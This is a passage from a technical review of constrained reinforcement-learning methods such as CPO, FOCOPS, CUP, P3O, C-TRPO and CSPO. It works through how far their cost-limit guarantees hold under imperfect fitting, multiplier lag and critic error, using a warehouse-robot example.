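Zhang and Ba instead advise leaving out the effect on later tokens when responses are long. They cite WARP, a method that includes this effect, which scored 10.6% on questions requiring a search engine, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. But WARP differs from GRPO in other ways. Their own method scored 42.3% with the reversed KL and 36.4% with the intended one, but adding a term that encourages varied outputs closed the gap. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to which penalty best limits the divergence. Even a correct gradient doesn't enforce a limit, because the optimiser can still increase the divergence if the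 gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

### Distance from the old policy or from a reference

The divergence condition concerns the distance between the new policy and the previous one, which a penalty towards a fixed reference doesn't control. Suppose the reference enters the zone half the time, the old policy enters with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.8. Both have a KL of 0.19 from the reference, so the penalty is the same before and after the update. But the TV between the old and new policies is 0.6, and if the robot takes the long aisle a quarter of the time, the cost return rises from 10 to 40, against a limit of 25. GRPO usually combines a reference penalty with PPO's clipping, so it relies on clipping to limit each update.

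A reference penalty can limit a policy's total drift from the reference model, which supports a different kind of cost bound. Suppose each response of a language model is either harmful, with a cost of 1, or harmless, with a cost of 0. The probability of harm can then exceed the reference model's by at most √(KL/2), where the KL covers whole responses. This bound holds for any policy, however many updates produced it, and has no factor of 1/(1 − γ)². But it is uninformative once the KL reaches 2, and it is useful only if the reference model is safe enough.

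It also requires an actual limit on the KL. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training reaches the exact optimum, the penalty implies that the probability of harm rises by at most 1/(2β). Keeping that bound to 0.1 requires a β of at least 5, but Shah and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 1.

Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, which gives up the limit on total drift. With a steady reward gradient, their equations imply that the parameters keep moving at a fraction

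(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

of their unpenalised speed. Here η is the weight on the old average, α is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the KL in the direction of movement. A fixed reference corresponds to η = 1, where the movement eventually stops. At their recommended η of 0.99 it only slows down, so the policy can end up any distance from where it started. The moving average also lags behind the previous policy, so the penalty doesn't enforce the divergence condition for a single update either.

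## What is lost when the ideal policy is fitted by supervised projection?

KL penalties alone leave out the cost. FOCOPS, from Zhang and colleagues, includes it by first solving CPO's constrained problem over all possible policies to find an ideal policy, then training the network to imitate it. The ideal policy meets all three conditions of the trust-region proofs, but the trained network may not.

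### The ideal policy and its imitation

CPO's problem is hard for a network because each parameter affects the policy in many states at once. If every state could have its own action probabilities, the problem would be convex, and its solution would have a simple form:

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp( [A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)] / λ ) / Z(s)

As in CPO, λ and ν are the dual variables for the distance and cost constraints. Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Actions with a high reward advantage and a low cost advantage become more likely, and a large λ keeps the changes small.

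Suppose each of the warehouse robot's trips starts at one of two gates with equal probability, and entering earns the same extra reward at both. Nobody works behind the first gate, but the second leads into an aisle with 125 unsafe steps. The old policy enters with probability 0.4 at either gate, so its cost return is ½ × 0.4 × 125 = 25, exactly at the limit. The ideal policy raises the probability to 0.5 at the first gate and keeps it at 0.4 at the second, where the cost penalty cancels the extra reward. Its cost return is still 25, and its average KL from the old policy is only 0.01.

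Zhang and colleagues prove that π* satisfies the cost bound in CPO's Proposition 2, but the robot instead runs the network obtained by minimising the projection loss, which is the KL from the network's policy to π*, averaged over states. If the network can't tell the two gates apart, it has to use one probability for both. The best fit is 0.449, which gives a cost return of 28.1. In this example the new policy fails the cost condition even though the advantages are exact, the optimiser finds the true minimum and the policy hardly moves. The FOCOPS abstract presents the bound as one on violations throughout training, but the theorem doesn't cover any policy that the network represents.

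The projection is also closely related to the KL penalties of the previous section. Multiplying the projection loss by λ gives

λ · KL(new, old) − E[ r · (A − νA_C) ] + λ · E[ log Z ],

where r is the likelihood ratio. The last term doesn't depend on the new policy. Fitting the ideal policy therefore amounts to maximising a cost-adjusted surrogate minus λ times the KL from the old policy. This is why a first-order method can do it: the gradient requires neither π* nor Z.

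### The algorithm aims at a different target

Even a perfect fit wouldn't guarantee the bound, because the practical algorithm doesn't solve the dual problem for λ and ν. That problem involves Z(s), a sum or integral over all actions in each state, which Zhang and colleagues consider impractical to compute for large problems. They therefore replace both multipliers with simpler choices.

"First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space" uses a hand-tuned λ that stays fixed during training. Its experiments with speed-limited robots used a λ of 1.5 and a trust-region radius δ of 0.02, with advantages rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the advantages in a state are roughly normal with that spread, and ν is zero, the target's KL from the old policy is 1/(2λ²) ≈ 0.22, which is 11 times δ. Under these assumptions, the target would be inside the trust region only if λ were at least 5.

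For ν they use a running rule with step size α:

ν ← ν − α · (d − J_C(π_k)),

and keep the result between zero and a chosen maximum. The exact derivative of the dual problem would compare d with the ideal policy's cost surrogate, not with the old policy's cost. The difference between the two is the average cost advantage under π*, divided by 1 − γ. Zhang and colleagues set that average to zero, arguing that π* is close to the old policy, whose own advantages average to zero. (Their published formula has the reward advantage in this place, but the derivation gives the cost advantage.) At γ = 0.99, however, an average of only 0.15 adds 15 to the predicted cost return.

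The rule therefore adjusts ν based on the last policy's violation, without predicting the next one. If the robot's cost return is 10 and the limit is 25, ν falls at every update until it reaches zero. Cost then has no effect on the target, even if the target's cost surrogate is far above 25.

FOCOPS has two checks on divergence, both weaker than CPO's line search. The first removes a state from the gradient once the KL there exceeds δ. Like clipping, this removes the gradient that moves the policy away without moving the policy back, and it also drops the state's KL term, which would have moved it back. The second check ends the update when the average KL exceeds δ, but the algorithm keeps the policy that exceeded the limit. If neither check is triggered, an update in the speed-limit experiments ends after at most 320 minibatch steps, however far the network still is from its target.

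The theorem also assumes that the old policy is within the cost limit, which the bound doesn't ensure. In two of the experiments, this assumption failed from the start. The running rule raised ν until the policy became feasible, but no theorem guarantees this recovery.

### A bound for the fitted policy

The FOCOPS paper doesn't bound the fitted policy's cost, but CPO's bound leads to a result in a few lines. Suppose the ideal policy really does meet the cost and divergence conditions, and let L be the projection loss that remains when the fit ends. The triangle inequality and Pinsker's inequality limit the new policy's distance from the old one:

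E[TV(new, old)] ≤ E[TV(new, ideal)] + E[TV(ideal, old)] ≤ √(L/2) + √(δ/2)

The imperfect fit also changes the cost surrogate. In each state, moving from the ideal action probabilities to the fitted ones changes the mean cost advantage by at most 2 · max|A_C| · TV(new, ideal). The fitted policy's cost surrogate is therefore at most

d + √(2L) · max|A_C| / (1 − γ).

Putting both results into CPO's bound gives

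J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ ε_C / (1 − γ)² + √(2L) · [ max|A_C| / (1 − γ) + γ ε_C / (1 − γ)² ],

where ε_C now belongs to the fitted policy. The last term is the price of the imperfect fit. The reward bound loses a term of the same form.

In the two-gate example, the best possible fit leaves a loss L of about 0.005. The table uses this value with δ = 0.02, ε_C = 0.1 and cost advantages of at most 1.

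| Source of the permitted excess | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for the ideal policy | 1.8 | 198 |
| Change in the cost surrogate | 1.0 | 10 |
| Extra distance from the old policy | 0.9 | 99 |
| Total for the fitted policy | 3.7 | 307 |

At γ = 0.9, the imperfect fit roughly doubles the permitted excess. At γ = 0.99, even the ideal policy's bound is uninformative if costs are at most 1 per step. Because the projection's share of the excess scales with the square root of the loss, reducing that share tenfold requires a loss a hundred times smaller.

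L is hard to measure because the training objective omits log Z. The average of log Z equals the KL from the old policy to the target, which is the projection loss before the first gradient step. Without it, we can measure how far the loss has fallen but not how much remains. Estimating Z would require the advantages of several actions in each state, and FOCOPS's critics estimate only state values.

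It is simpler to measure the new policy's own cost surrogate and its divergence from the old policy. In the two-gate example, an accurate estimate of the cost surrogate would be 28.1, so the implementation could reject the update without knowing L.

### CUP puts the cost limit into the projection

CUP, from Yang and colleagues, also has two steps, but its projection includes the cost limit. It first looks for the network policy that maximises

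reward surrogate − α · √KL(old, new).

This intermediate policy may be unsafe. CUP then looks for the nearest network policy that satisfies

cost surrogate + β · √KL(old, new) ≤ d.

The second term is a safety margin that grows with the distance from the old policy. Achiam and colleagues use the same kind of margin, with a coefficient from theory, in the penalised update that keeps every policy safe. In CUP, the user chooses the coefficients α and β.

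Yang and colleagues state a theorem for the projected policy in which the permitted excess is proportional to β. This can't be right, because a larger safety margin should make the excess smaller. With β at zero, the theorem would guarantee that the policy is within the limit, but the projection would accept the robot's proposal from the start of this discussion, which had a surrogate cost of 25 and a true cost of 30. The error is in the proof, where they multiply the distance term of the bound by β without justification. They use the same step to derive their asymptotic safety guarantee, by letting β go to zero.

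CPO's bound gives a correct version. Any policy that satisfies CUP's constraint, with an ordinary cost surrogate, has

J_C(new) ≤ d + (K − β) · √KL(old, new), where K = √2 · γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

The excess disappears once β reaches K. At γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, K is about 1,400. A smaller β reduces the excess but doesn't remove it, and the KL then needs a limit as well.

Neither version covers the error left by an unfinished projection. The published theorem assumes that CUP solves both steps exactly, that the old policy is feasible, and that the KL is nearly the same in both directions. Its proof also relies on an inequality for projections onto convex sets, but a neural network's feasible policies don't generally form a convex set. The practical algorithm approximates the projection with gradient steps on the KL plus ν times the constraint violation, and it updates ν during training by the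 same kind of rule as FOCOPS. The constraint may still be violated when the gradient steps end, so CUP needs a final check, as FOCOPS does, even though its projection includes the cost.

### Bounds for generalised advantage estimation

Yang and colleagues also extend CPO's bound to generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which CPO, FOCOPS and CUP all use to estimate advantages. GAE adds up the critic's one-step prediction errors after an action, with weights that shrink by a factor γμ per step. μ is commonly 0.95, though Achiam and colleagues varied it for cost.

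Compared with CPO's error term, theirs has the extra factor

(1 − μ) · [ 1 + γμ(|S| − 1) ],

where |S| is the number of states. At γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.95, this factor is above 1 as soon as there are more than 21 states. For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, it is infinite. The extension isn't needed if the critic is exact, because the later prediction errors then average to zero under the old policy. GAE's average is the true advantage for every μ, and CPO's bound applies unchanged.

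A second problem is that the cost surrogate in CUP's practical update multiplies the average GAE advantage by (1 − γμ)/(1 − γ), which is about 6 at these settings, while CPO's surrogate multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Suppose a new policy raises the expected cost by 0.01 at every step. Its cost return rises by 1, but CUP's surrogate rises by only 0.06. The smaller factor would be correct if the new policy also chose the later actions in the GAE sum. In the formula, the old policy chooses those later actions, and only the first action receives a likelihood ratio. A policy can therefore satisfy CUP's cost constraint but fail the cost condition in CPO's proof, unless β is large enough to compensate.

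The paper's earlier version, *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022), reports a bound that is tighter than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when μ is zero. The later version's bound equals CPO's in that case, so it does not support the earlier claim. The error term also changed. It shrinks in problems with very many states in the earlier version but grows with the number of states in the later one.

### A bound that does cover the fitted network

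Constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), introduced in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022), has a bound for the network itself. It uses the same exponential formula as FOCOPS, but its critics evaluate actions as well as states, so it can sample several actions in each state of a batch and estimate Z directly. It then solves the dual problem for both multipliers at every update. Liu and colleagues prove that this problem is convex and usually has a single solution, so a standard solver can find it.

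Training then makes the target's preferred actions more likely under the network, subject to a limit on the average KL from the old policy. This fit minimises the KL from the target to the network, whereas FOCOPS minimises the KL from the network to the target. The difference is minor for small updates. In the two-gate example, the best fit would be 0.45 instead of 0.449.

With δ as the KL limit for the fit, the cost bound is

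J_C(new) ≤ d + ε_C / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

The bound includes the middle term because the fit contains no cost constraint. Liu and colleagues allow for the largest possible rise in the cost surrogate. Their proof doesn't use the target's feasibility or quality, so the bound would hold even if the network had moved towards the most dangerous actions within the KL limit.

At γ = 0.9, with δ = 0.02 and ε_C = 0.1 as before, this bound permits an excess of 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the bound that uses the projection loss. But it requires the old policy to be feasible. If the old policy is over the limit, its cost replaces d, as in CPO's recovery steps. The projection-loss bound starts from d whenever a feasible target exists within the trust region. FOCOPS could also have the CVPO bound if its code restored the last policy whose average KL was within δ.

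The practical version of CVPO enforces the theorem's KL limit with adaptive penalties and gradient steps, so the limit may not hold exactly. It also averages the KL over states from a replay buffer, which stores experience from many earlier policies, while the bound requires an average over the states that the old policy visits. Reusing old experience makes training much more sample-efficient, but a small average KL on the buffer doesn't guarantee a small one on the old policy's states.

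The target may not be feasible either. CVPO's cost constraint averages the expected future cost over all states in the batch, while J_C is the expected cost from the start of a trip. Ignoring the discount, suppose every trip goes through an aisle with 49 unsafe steps, so J_C is 49. The remaining cost falls from 49 at the entrance to 1 at the last step, so its average over the aisle is 25, which would satisfy a limit of 25.

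Liu and colleagues also claim two guarantees that mainly concern the target. The first is steady improvement in reward. The target's return minus a penalty for the distance between the target and the network provably never falls, but the network's own return can still drop.

The second is recovery from a bad fit. If the old policy is feasible and the KL limit for the fit is smaller than the one for the target, the old policy will be within the KL limit for the next target. Liu and colleagues conclude that the next target must be feasible, however badly the network fitted the last one. For Gaussian policies, they extend this to two bad fits in a row if the fit's limit is less than an eighth of the target's. But the next update estimates the old policy's cost with a surrogate based on the new policy. If that estimate is too high, there may be no feasible target. Even if there is one, the network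 may again fit it badly.

An experiment supports keeping the KL limit on the fit. Without it, the network failed to meet the cost limit on a task in which a simulated car had to avoid moving obstacles, and it earned less reward on two other tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because without the KL limit the network can collapse onto the actions that look best in the current batch.

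## What do multipliers and penalties on cost guarantee inside a clipped loss?

The most widely used first-order methods add the cost to PPO's clipped loss with some weight, instead of imitating an ideal policy. They differ mainly in how they choose the weight. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts it between updates, while P3O uses a large weight that applies only above the cost limit. Newer methods build on one or both of these ideas.

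### A multiplier that lags behind the cost

PPO-Lagrangian maximises the reward surrogate minus λ times the cost surrogate, both in clipped form. After measuring a policy's cost return, it updates the multiplier by the running rule that FOCOPS uses for ν:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π_k) − d)),

where η is the step size. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations, so it stays small until several of them have added up.

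In a simple model, each update changes the warehouse robot's cost return by 10 · (1 − λ). The reward alone raises the cost return by 10 per update, and a multiplier of 1 cancels that increase. The limit is 25, η is 0.02 and λ starts at zero.

| Policy | Cost return | λ after measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 45.2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 47.4 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 29.7 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 1.61 |
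| 12 | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 11.6 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 30.7 | 0.11 |

When the cost first passes the limit, λ is only 0.1 and the cost keeps rising. By the time the cost is nearly back at the limit, λ has reached 2, so the robot becomes far too cautious and λ falls again. This cycle repeats about every 14 updates, and each cycle includes seven unsafe policies in a row.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognise this pattern from control engineering. A controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to oscillate, lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the error. In continuous time, the policy and multiplier together obey the equation of a forced oscillator, with damping that comes from the curvature of the reward and cost. The robot model has no damping, so its oscillations never die out. Real tasks usually have some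 damping, but the delay remains. On nine simulated robot tasks, *CSPO* reports that PPO-Lagrangian took between 5 and 26 updates on average to return within the limit after a violation.

The rule does give one average-iterate guarantee. Each measurement changes λ by η times the excess cost, or by more if λ would otherwise go below zero. If λ starts at zero, the excesses over a run add up to at most the final λ divided by η. In the robot model λ never goes above 2, so the average excess over K policies is at most 100/K. This still allows a cost of 47.4 at every peak. The guarantee also requires accurate cost measurements and a multiplier that stays bounded, which PPO's updates don't ensure. Capping the multiplier doesn't help, because violations no longer add to the running total once λ reaches the cap.

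Stooke and colleagues add two terms to speed up the correction. A proportional term adds a multiple of the current excess to the weight, and a derivative term adds a multiple of the rate at which the cost is rising. Together with the running total, they form a PID controller. In the robot model, a proportional term of 0.05 per unit of excess lowers the peak cost from 47.4 to 37.5. The cost then settles near 25, but only after eight policies in a row exceed the limit.

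Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term can only add damping, but they warn that the derivative term may cause instability, and they leave a rigorous analysis to future work. The benefit of PID may also depend on the setting, since *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after a lot of tuning.

In contrast to these repairs, convergence proofs for the ordinary rule rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this slow change may allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

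### Improvement in a weighted sum

During a single update λ is fixed, so PPO in effect trains on one combined reward. Any improvement theorem, even one for an idealised PPO, then applies to J − λJ_C. With λ at 0.5, an update that raises the reward return by 15 and the cost return from 20 to 40 improves this combined objective by 5.

A new policy that scores at least as well as the old one therefore satisfies one inequality on the weighted sum of reward and cost, rather than a separate condition on each. The cost surrogate can rise by at most the gain in the reward surrogate divided by λ. At the start of training, when λ is close to zero, this bound hardly limits the cost.

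The improvements don't accumulate over a run either, because once λ has changed, an earlier policy may score higher under the new weight than the policy that replaced it.

### Penalties that are exact

P3O avoids the delay by penalising a violation within the update that would cause it. It maximises

reward surrogate − κ · max(0, cost surrogate − d),

with clipped versions of both surrogates.

The Lagrange multiplier λ* of the constrained problem is the extra reward that each additional unit of expected cost would allow at the limit. The penalty holds the best policy to the limit when κ is larger than λ*. Suppose λ* is 0.4 for the robot. If κ is 0.5, each unit above the limit adds 0.4 reward but 0.5 penalty, so the best policy stops exactly at the limit. If κ is 0.3, each unit still brings a net gain of 0.1, so the best policy goes on to the edge of the trust region. A squared penalty, ½κ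 · excess², has zero slope at the limit, so its best policy always exceeds the limit, here by 0.4/κ, however large κ is.

A penalty is called exact if the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions for some finite κ. Milosevic and colleagues prove this for κ > λ* when the reward surrogate is concave, the constraints are convex and some policy is strictly within them. The penalised objective for a policy above the limit is its reward minus κ times the excess, which is less than its reward minus λ* times the excess. Under these assumptions, that second quantity is at most the reward of the best policy within the limit, so a policy above the limit can't solve the penalised problem.

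κ must be strictly greater than λ*. The original P3O theorem, by Zhang and colleagues, allows the two to be equal, but at κ = 0.4 the robot's unsafe policies would tie with the safe optimum. Milosevic and colleagues make the same mistake in their main text, although their appendix has the correct condition.

If the penalty is exact and the update also limits the KL divergence, the exact solution of P3O's penalised problem is CPO's ideal policy. That policy meets all three conditions, so both of CPO's bounds apply to it.

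### What exactness leaves out

Nobody knows λ* in advance, and it changes at every update. CPO approximates it with a multiplier ν, calculated from the curvature of the KL divergence, and P3O was designed partly to avoid this computation. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ at every gradient step up to a maximum, or rescaling the advantages to a standard deviation of about 1 and keeping κ fixed. They used κ = 20 in their experiments. Rescaling makes one value of κ suit more tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the value is large enough.

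Rescaling the cost advantages can also move the limit. Suppose the robot's cost return is 10, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99. The slack in P3O's loss is then 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 per step. If the cost advantages have a standard deviation of 5 and the implementation divides them by it without rescaling the slack, the penalty stays at zero until the cost surrogate has risen by the equivalent of 75 in cost return, instead of 15.

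The assumptions of concavity and convexity also generally fail for neural networks, as they did in the proof for CUP. Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof that the constrained optimum also maximises the Lagrangian, which can fail for a network. If the old policy is so unsafe that the trust region contains no policy within the limit, the theorem doesn't apply, though the penalty still gives the optimiser a direction to follow.

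Finally, a few passes of minibatch gradient steps won't solve the penalised problem exactly. A weaker result survives if the implementation checks that the final score is no lower than the old policy's:

new surrogate excess ≤ old excess + (gain in reward surrogate) / κ.

This follows from comparing the two scores, and it holds even if κ is below the threshold. With κ = 20, a gain of 10 in the reward surrogate would allow the cost surrogate to exceed its limit by at most 0.5. P3O's pseudocode includes neither this check nor a stricter, direct test of the cost surrogate.

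None of this removes the difference between the surrogate and the true cost. The exactness theorem for P3O concerns states visited by the new policy, but the algorithm uses states visited by the old one. For one constraint, Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the penalised score by a quantity proportional to (1 + κ)√δ, where δ is the average KL. They conclude that a very large κ is harmful. That may be true of the score, and of noisy gradients, but CPO's cost bound doesn't contain κ.

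### A trust region that excludes unsafe policies

C-TRPO, a second-order method, builds the cost limit into the trust region. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, replace the KL limit with

KL + β · B ≤ δ,

where B is a barrier divergence that grows as the new policy's cost approaches the limit. Let b be the old policy's slack, d − J_C(π_k), and let u be the fraction of it that the new policy uses up according to the cost surrogate. With a logarithmic barrier,

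B = −u − ln(1 − u),

and B is infinite if u is 1 or more.

For the robot with a cost of 10 and a limit of 25, B is 0.19 when an update uses half the slack and 3.6 when it uses 99%. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use at most 13% of the slack, so the cost surrogate can rise from 10 to at most about 12. Every policy in the trust region therefore meets the cost limit as measured by the surrogate.

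Ordinary log barriers, like the one Ni and Kamgarpour use, add a term to the reward, which shifts the optimum away from the cost limit. C-TRPO's barrier avoids this because it is recentered on the current policy at each update, so its value and slope are zero there. It slows the policy's approach to the cost limit without changing the objective.

The barrier is never negative, so the KL is also at most δ and C-TRPO keeps CPO's reward bound. Its cost bound has two advantages over CPO's. The bound starts from the new policy's own cost surrogate, which may be well below d, and any slack the update uses lowers the limit on its KL. An update that uses 10% of the slack can have a KL of at most 0.0046, which at γ = 0.99 cuts the permitted excess from about 1,400 · ε_C to 950 · ε_C.

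Milosevic and colleagues also state that as β grows, the bound becomes a guarantee that the cost return never rises. This is wrong, because the true cost can rise while the cost surrogate stays the same. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors with equal probability and the same expected cost. A new policy takes 5 more unsafe steps in the right corridor and 5 fewer in the left, and it goes right 55% of the time. The cost surrogate doesn't change, so B is zero for every β, but the true cost rises by 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5.

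The version of C-TRPO with true costs in the barrier would keep every policy safe if it started from a safe one. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute that update, because it requires the true cost of a policy that hasn't run yet. They prove that training stays safe and reaches the best safe policy in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the surrogate error disappears. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy. For steps of ordinary size, they say that the policies stay safe if δ is small enough and the estimates are accurate enough, but they don't give a number.

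The C-TRPO experiments also use a weaker barrier than the logarithmic one, based on the function x log x. With this function, the surrogate barrier rises only to b at the limit before jumping to infinity. Returns are multiplied by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the barrier allows an update to use all the remaining slack once the cost return is within 1 of the limit, and C-TRPO's cost condition is then hardly stricter than CPO's.

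If a policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps like CPO's until the cost falls below a stricter threshold, which was 80% of the limit in the experiments. With a limit of 25, reward training would resume once the cost fell below 20. Both this margin and the barrier reduce violations. In a comparison that switched each off, C-TRPO without the stricter threshold still had smaller total violations over training than CPO with it.

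### What C3PO keeps of the barrier

C3PO turns this into a PPO-style method. Milosevic and colleagues first limit the barrier and the KL separately. For updates that raise the cost surrogate, the barrier increases with u, so limiting the barrier is the same as limiting u. The barrier therefore reduces to the rule that an update may use at most a fraction w of the remaining slack.

The experiments used w = 0.05. From a cost of 10, the cost surrogate may rise by 0.75, and after 45 updates that each use their full allowance, a tenth of the original slack is left. C3PO enforces this rule with P3O's penalty, moved to the new threshold:

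κ · max(0, rise in cost surrogate − w·b).

With w = 1, this is P3O. The penalty takes the same form when the old policy already exceeds the limit, so C3PO can train from an unsafe policy without a separate recovery step.

The moving threshold protects against surrogate error while there is slack. In the robot's first update, the true cost could exceed the surrogate by more than 14 before breaking the limit. This margin shrinks with the slack near the limit, but the corridor example shows that the surrogate's error does not necessarily shrink too.

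C3PO simplifies C-TRPO's update by dropping every part that enforces a condition. C-TRPO's trust region excludes policies that use too much slack, whereas C3PO only penalizes the excess at κ per unit, which may be too little. The threshold for κ is also at least as high as in P3O, because the first units of cost usually bring the largest gains in reward. C3PO used κ = 30, compared with P3O's 20, but no theorem shows that 30 is enough. Clipping replaces the KL limit without enforcing it, and C3PO has no line search to reject a bad update.

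The exactness proof covers exact solutions of the penalised problem before clipping, and Milosevic and colleagues leave further guarantees to future work. C3PO stayed within the cost limit on most of their tasks, but on one navigation task its final cost was 53 against a limit of 25.

### Scaling the correction to the slope of the cost

CSPO, published in June 2026, keeps PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier and adds a penalty that acts immediately. Write g for the amount by which the cost surrogate exceeds the limit. If the cost were linear in the network's parameters, the shortest step back to the limit would have length g divided by the norm of the cost gradient. CSPO turns this into a squared penalty, so that the total weight on cost becomes

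λ + α · max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖².

α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that a full step of this kind should remove. With α = 0.3 and a violation of 5, the extra weight is 0.015 if the gradient norm is 10 and 0.00015 if it is 100. When the cost changes quickly, a small weight is enough and a large one might overshoot. The extra term works much like Stooke and colleagues' proportional term, but its strength adapts to the slope.

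*CSPO* contains three main theoretical claims. The first is that the penalty does not change the constrained problem's KKT points, which are the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. This is correct because the penalty and its gradient are zero wherever the policy is within the limit. But any smooth penalty with that property also leaves the KKT points unchanged, and the claim doesn't show that training reaches one.

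The second claim is that an idealised version of CSPO converges to an approximate KKT point in a number of steps proportional to ε⁻⁶. The proof restricts λ to values between 0 and λ_max. The largest value of λ·g in that range is λ_max · max(0, g), which is P3O's penalty with κ = λ_max. So λ_max has to exceed the same unknown multiplier λ*, or the method may settle at an unsafe policy. The proof also relies on a theorem about a fixed objective, whereas CSPO recalculates its surrogates and weight at every update.

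The third claim comes closest to a guarantee for a single update. If the violation is larger than about

G_R · G_g / α,

where G_R and G_g are upper bounds on the norms of the reward and cost gradients, a sufficiently small gradient step reduces it. Below that level the reward gradient may still win, and the violation can grow. With G_R = 1, G_g = 10 and α = 0.3, the level is 33, which is more than the usual limit of 25. The result covers one small step on the surrogate, while an actual update takes many, on clipped losses and with the Adam optimiser.

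The level also rises with the gradient of the cost, so the guarantee is weakest where a small change in the policy affects the cost most. This fits the experiments, in which a simulated humanoid needed an average of 2.3 updates to return to safety where the gradient was small and 6.2 where it was large.

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. The immediate penalty may explain much of the difference, because APPO, a similar method with a squared penalty but no scaling by slope, recovered even faster than CSPO on three of the tasks.

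## What does critic error do to the guarantees?

The multipliers, penalties and acceptance tests in the previous sections all use estimated costs. We can calculate the divergence between two policies from their action probabilities, so the divergence condition doesn't depend on a critic, but the reward and cost conditions do. If the cost critic is wrong, a policy can pass the cost test and still violate the cost condition.

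### A bound for any critic

CPO's theory already allows for a wrong critic, a fact that later work rarely uses. The main theorem by Achiam and colleagues doesn't require the old policy's true value function V. It holds for any function f of the state, with the one-step prediction error

δ_f = C + γ · f(next state) − f(state)

in place of the cost advantage. The cost surrogate becomes

J_C(π_k) + E[ (r − 1) · δ_f ] / (1 − γ),

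where r is the likelihood ratio and the states and actions come from the old policy. The constant ε_C becomes ε_f, the largest absolute mean of δ_f under the new policy in any state.

With f = V, the −1 makes no difference because the old policy's true advantages average to zero. A wrong critic's prediction errors may have a nonzero average, which the −1 removes. Centring the cost advantages in each batch has the same effect. If the code does neither, the surrogate is off even when the policy hasn't changed, by the difference between the true cost return and the critic's prediction at the start of the episode.

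Now let e(s) be the critic's error in state s. It changes the mean of δ_f by γ times the expected error in the next state, minus the error in the current one. So ε_f is at most ε_C + (1 + γ) · max|e|, and the permitted excess grows by

2γ(1 + γ) · max|e| / (1 − γ)² · E[TV].

CPO's usual trust-region radius of 0.01 allows an average total variation distance of about 0.07 between the old and new policies. At γ = 0.99, a critic whose error is at most the cost of one unsafe step adds about 2,800 to the constraint violation that the bound permits. The bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful.

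This figure is for an error that varies as much as possible between states. A uniform error does no harm here. If the critic is 10 too low everywhere, every δ_f shifts by the same amount, and the −1 cancels the shift. We can therefore subtract any constant from f before applying the theorem, which replaces max|e| with half the difference between the largest and smallest errors. A critic is dangerous when it underestimates high-cost states more than low-cost ones.

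### Smaller steps help less

Halving the step cuts the surrogate's error to about a quarter if the critic is exact. With a wrong critic, ε_f doesn't go to zero as the step shrinks, and part of the error falls only in proportion to the step.

Suppose the warehouse robot's critic is exact except at the entrance to the long aisle, where it predicts 65 more unsafe steps instead of 125. The first row of the table shows the original proposal, which doubled both risky probabilities, and the rows below it show shorter update steps.

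| Step | True cost | Surrogate with exact critic | Surrogate with wrong critic | Error from changed visits | Error from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 25 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Half | 18.75 | 17.5 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Quarter | 14.06 | 13.75 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

At the full step length, most of the error comes from changes in which states the policy visits. At a quarter of that length, most of it comes from the critic. A larger critic error could reverse the sign of the predicted change. If the critic predicted fewer than 25 unsafe steps for the long aisle, the surrogate would predict that any shift towards that aisle, however small, would reduce unsafe steps. The line search relies on the argument that a short enough step is safe, and that argument would then fail.

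Achiam and colleagues point out that the best choice of f is the new policy's own value function, which makes ε_f zero and the surrogate exact. Under the robot's proposed policy, the expected number of unsafe steps is 30 from the gate and 75 from the fork. With those values in the critic, the estimate from the old policy's data is 10 + 15 + 5 = 30, the true cost. No practical algorithm can do this, since it would need a new value function for every candidate policy. But it means that critic errors in the direction of the coming policy change are helpful, and that a critic still describing an earlier policy tends to err in the wrong direction.

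The theorem covers one-step prediction errors and exact averages over the old policy's visits. Real algorithms average over a finite batch, and most use GAE, which combines prediction errors over many steps. The GAE bounds by Yang and colleagues are no help with continuous states, but some algebra shows how much of the critic's error GAE lets through. An error j steps ahead enters the advantage with weight

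γ(1 − μ) · (γμ)^(j−1),

where μ is GAE's weighting parameter. At γ = 0.99 and μ = 0.95, an error in the next state alone has a weight of 5%, so the robot's wrong prediction at the aisle entrance would hardly matter. If the critic is equally wrong in every later state, the weights add up to 83%. At the settings that Achiam and colleagues used for the ant's and humanoid's costs, with μ = 0.5, they add up to 99%. GAE therefore protects against isolated errors but not against a critic that underestimates a whole region.

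### Error in the measured cost moves the limit

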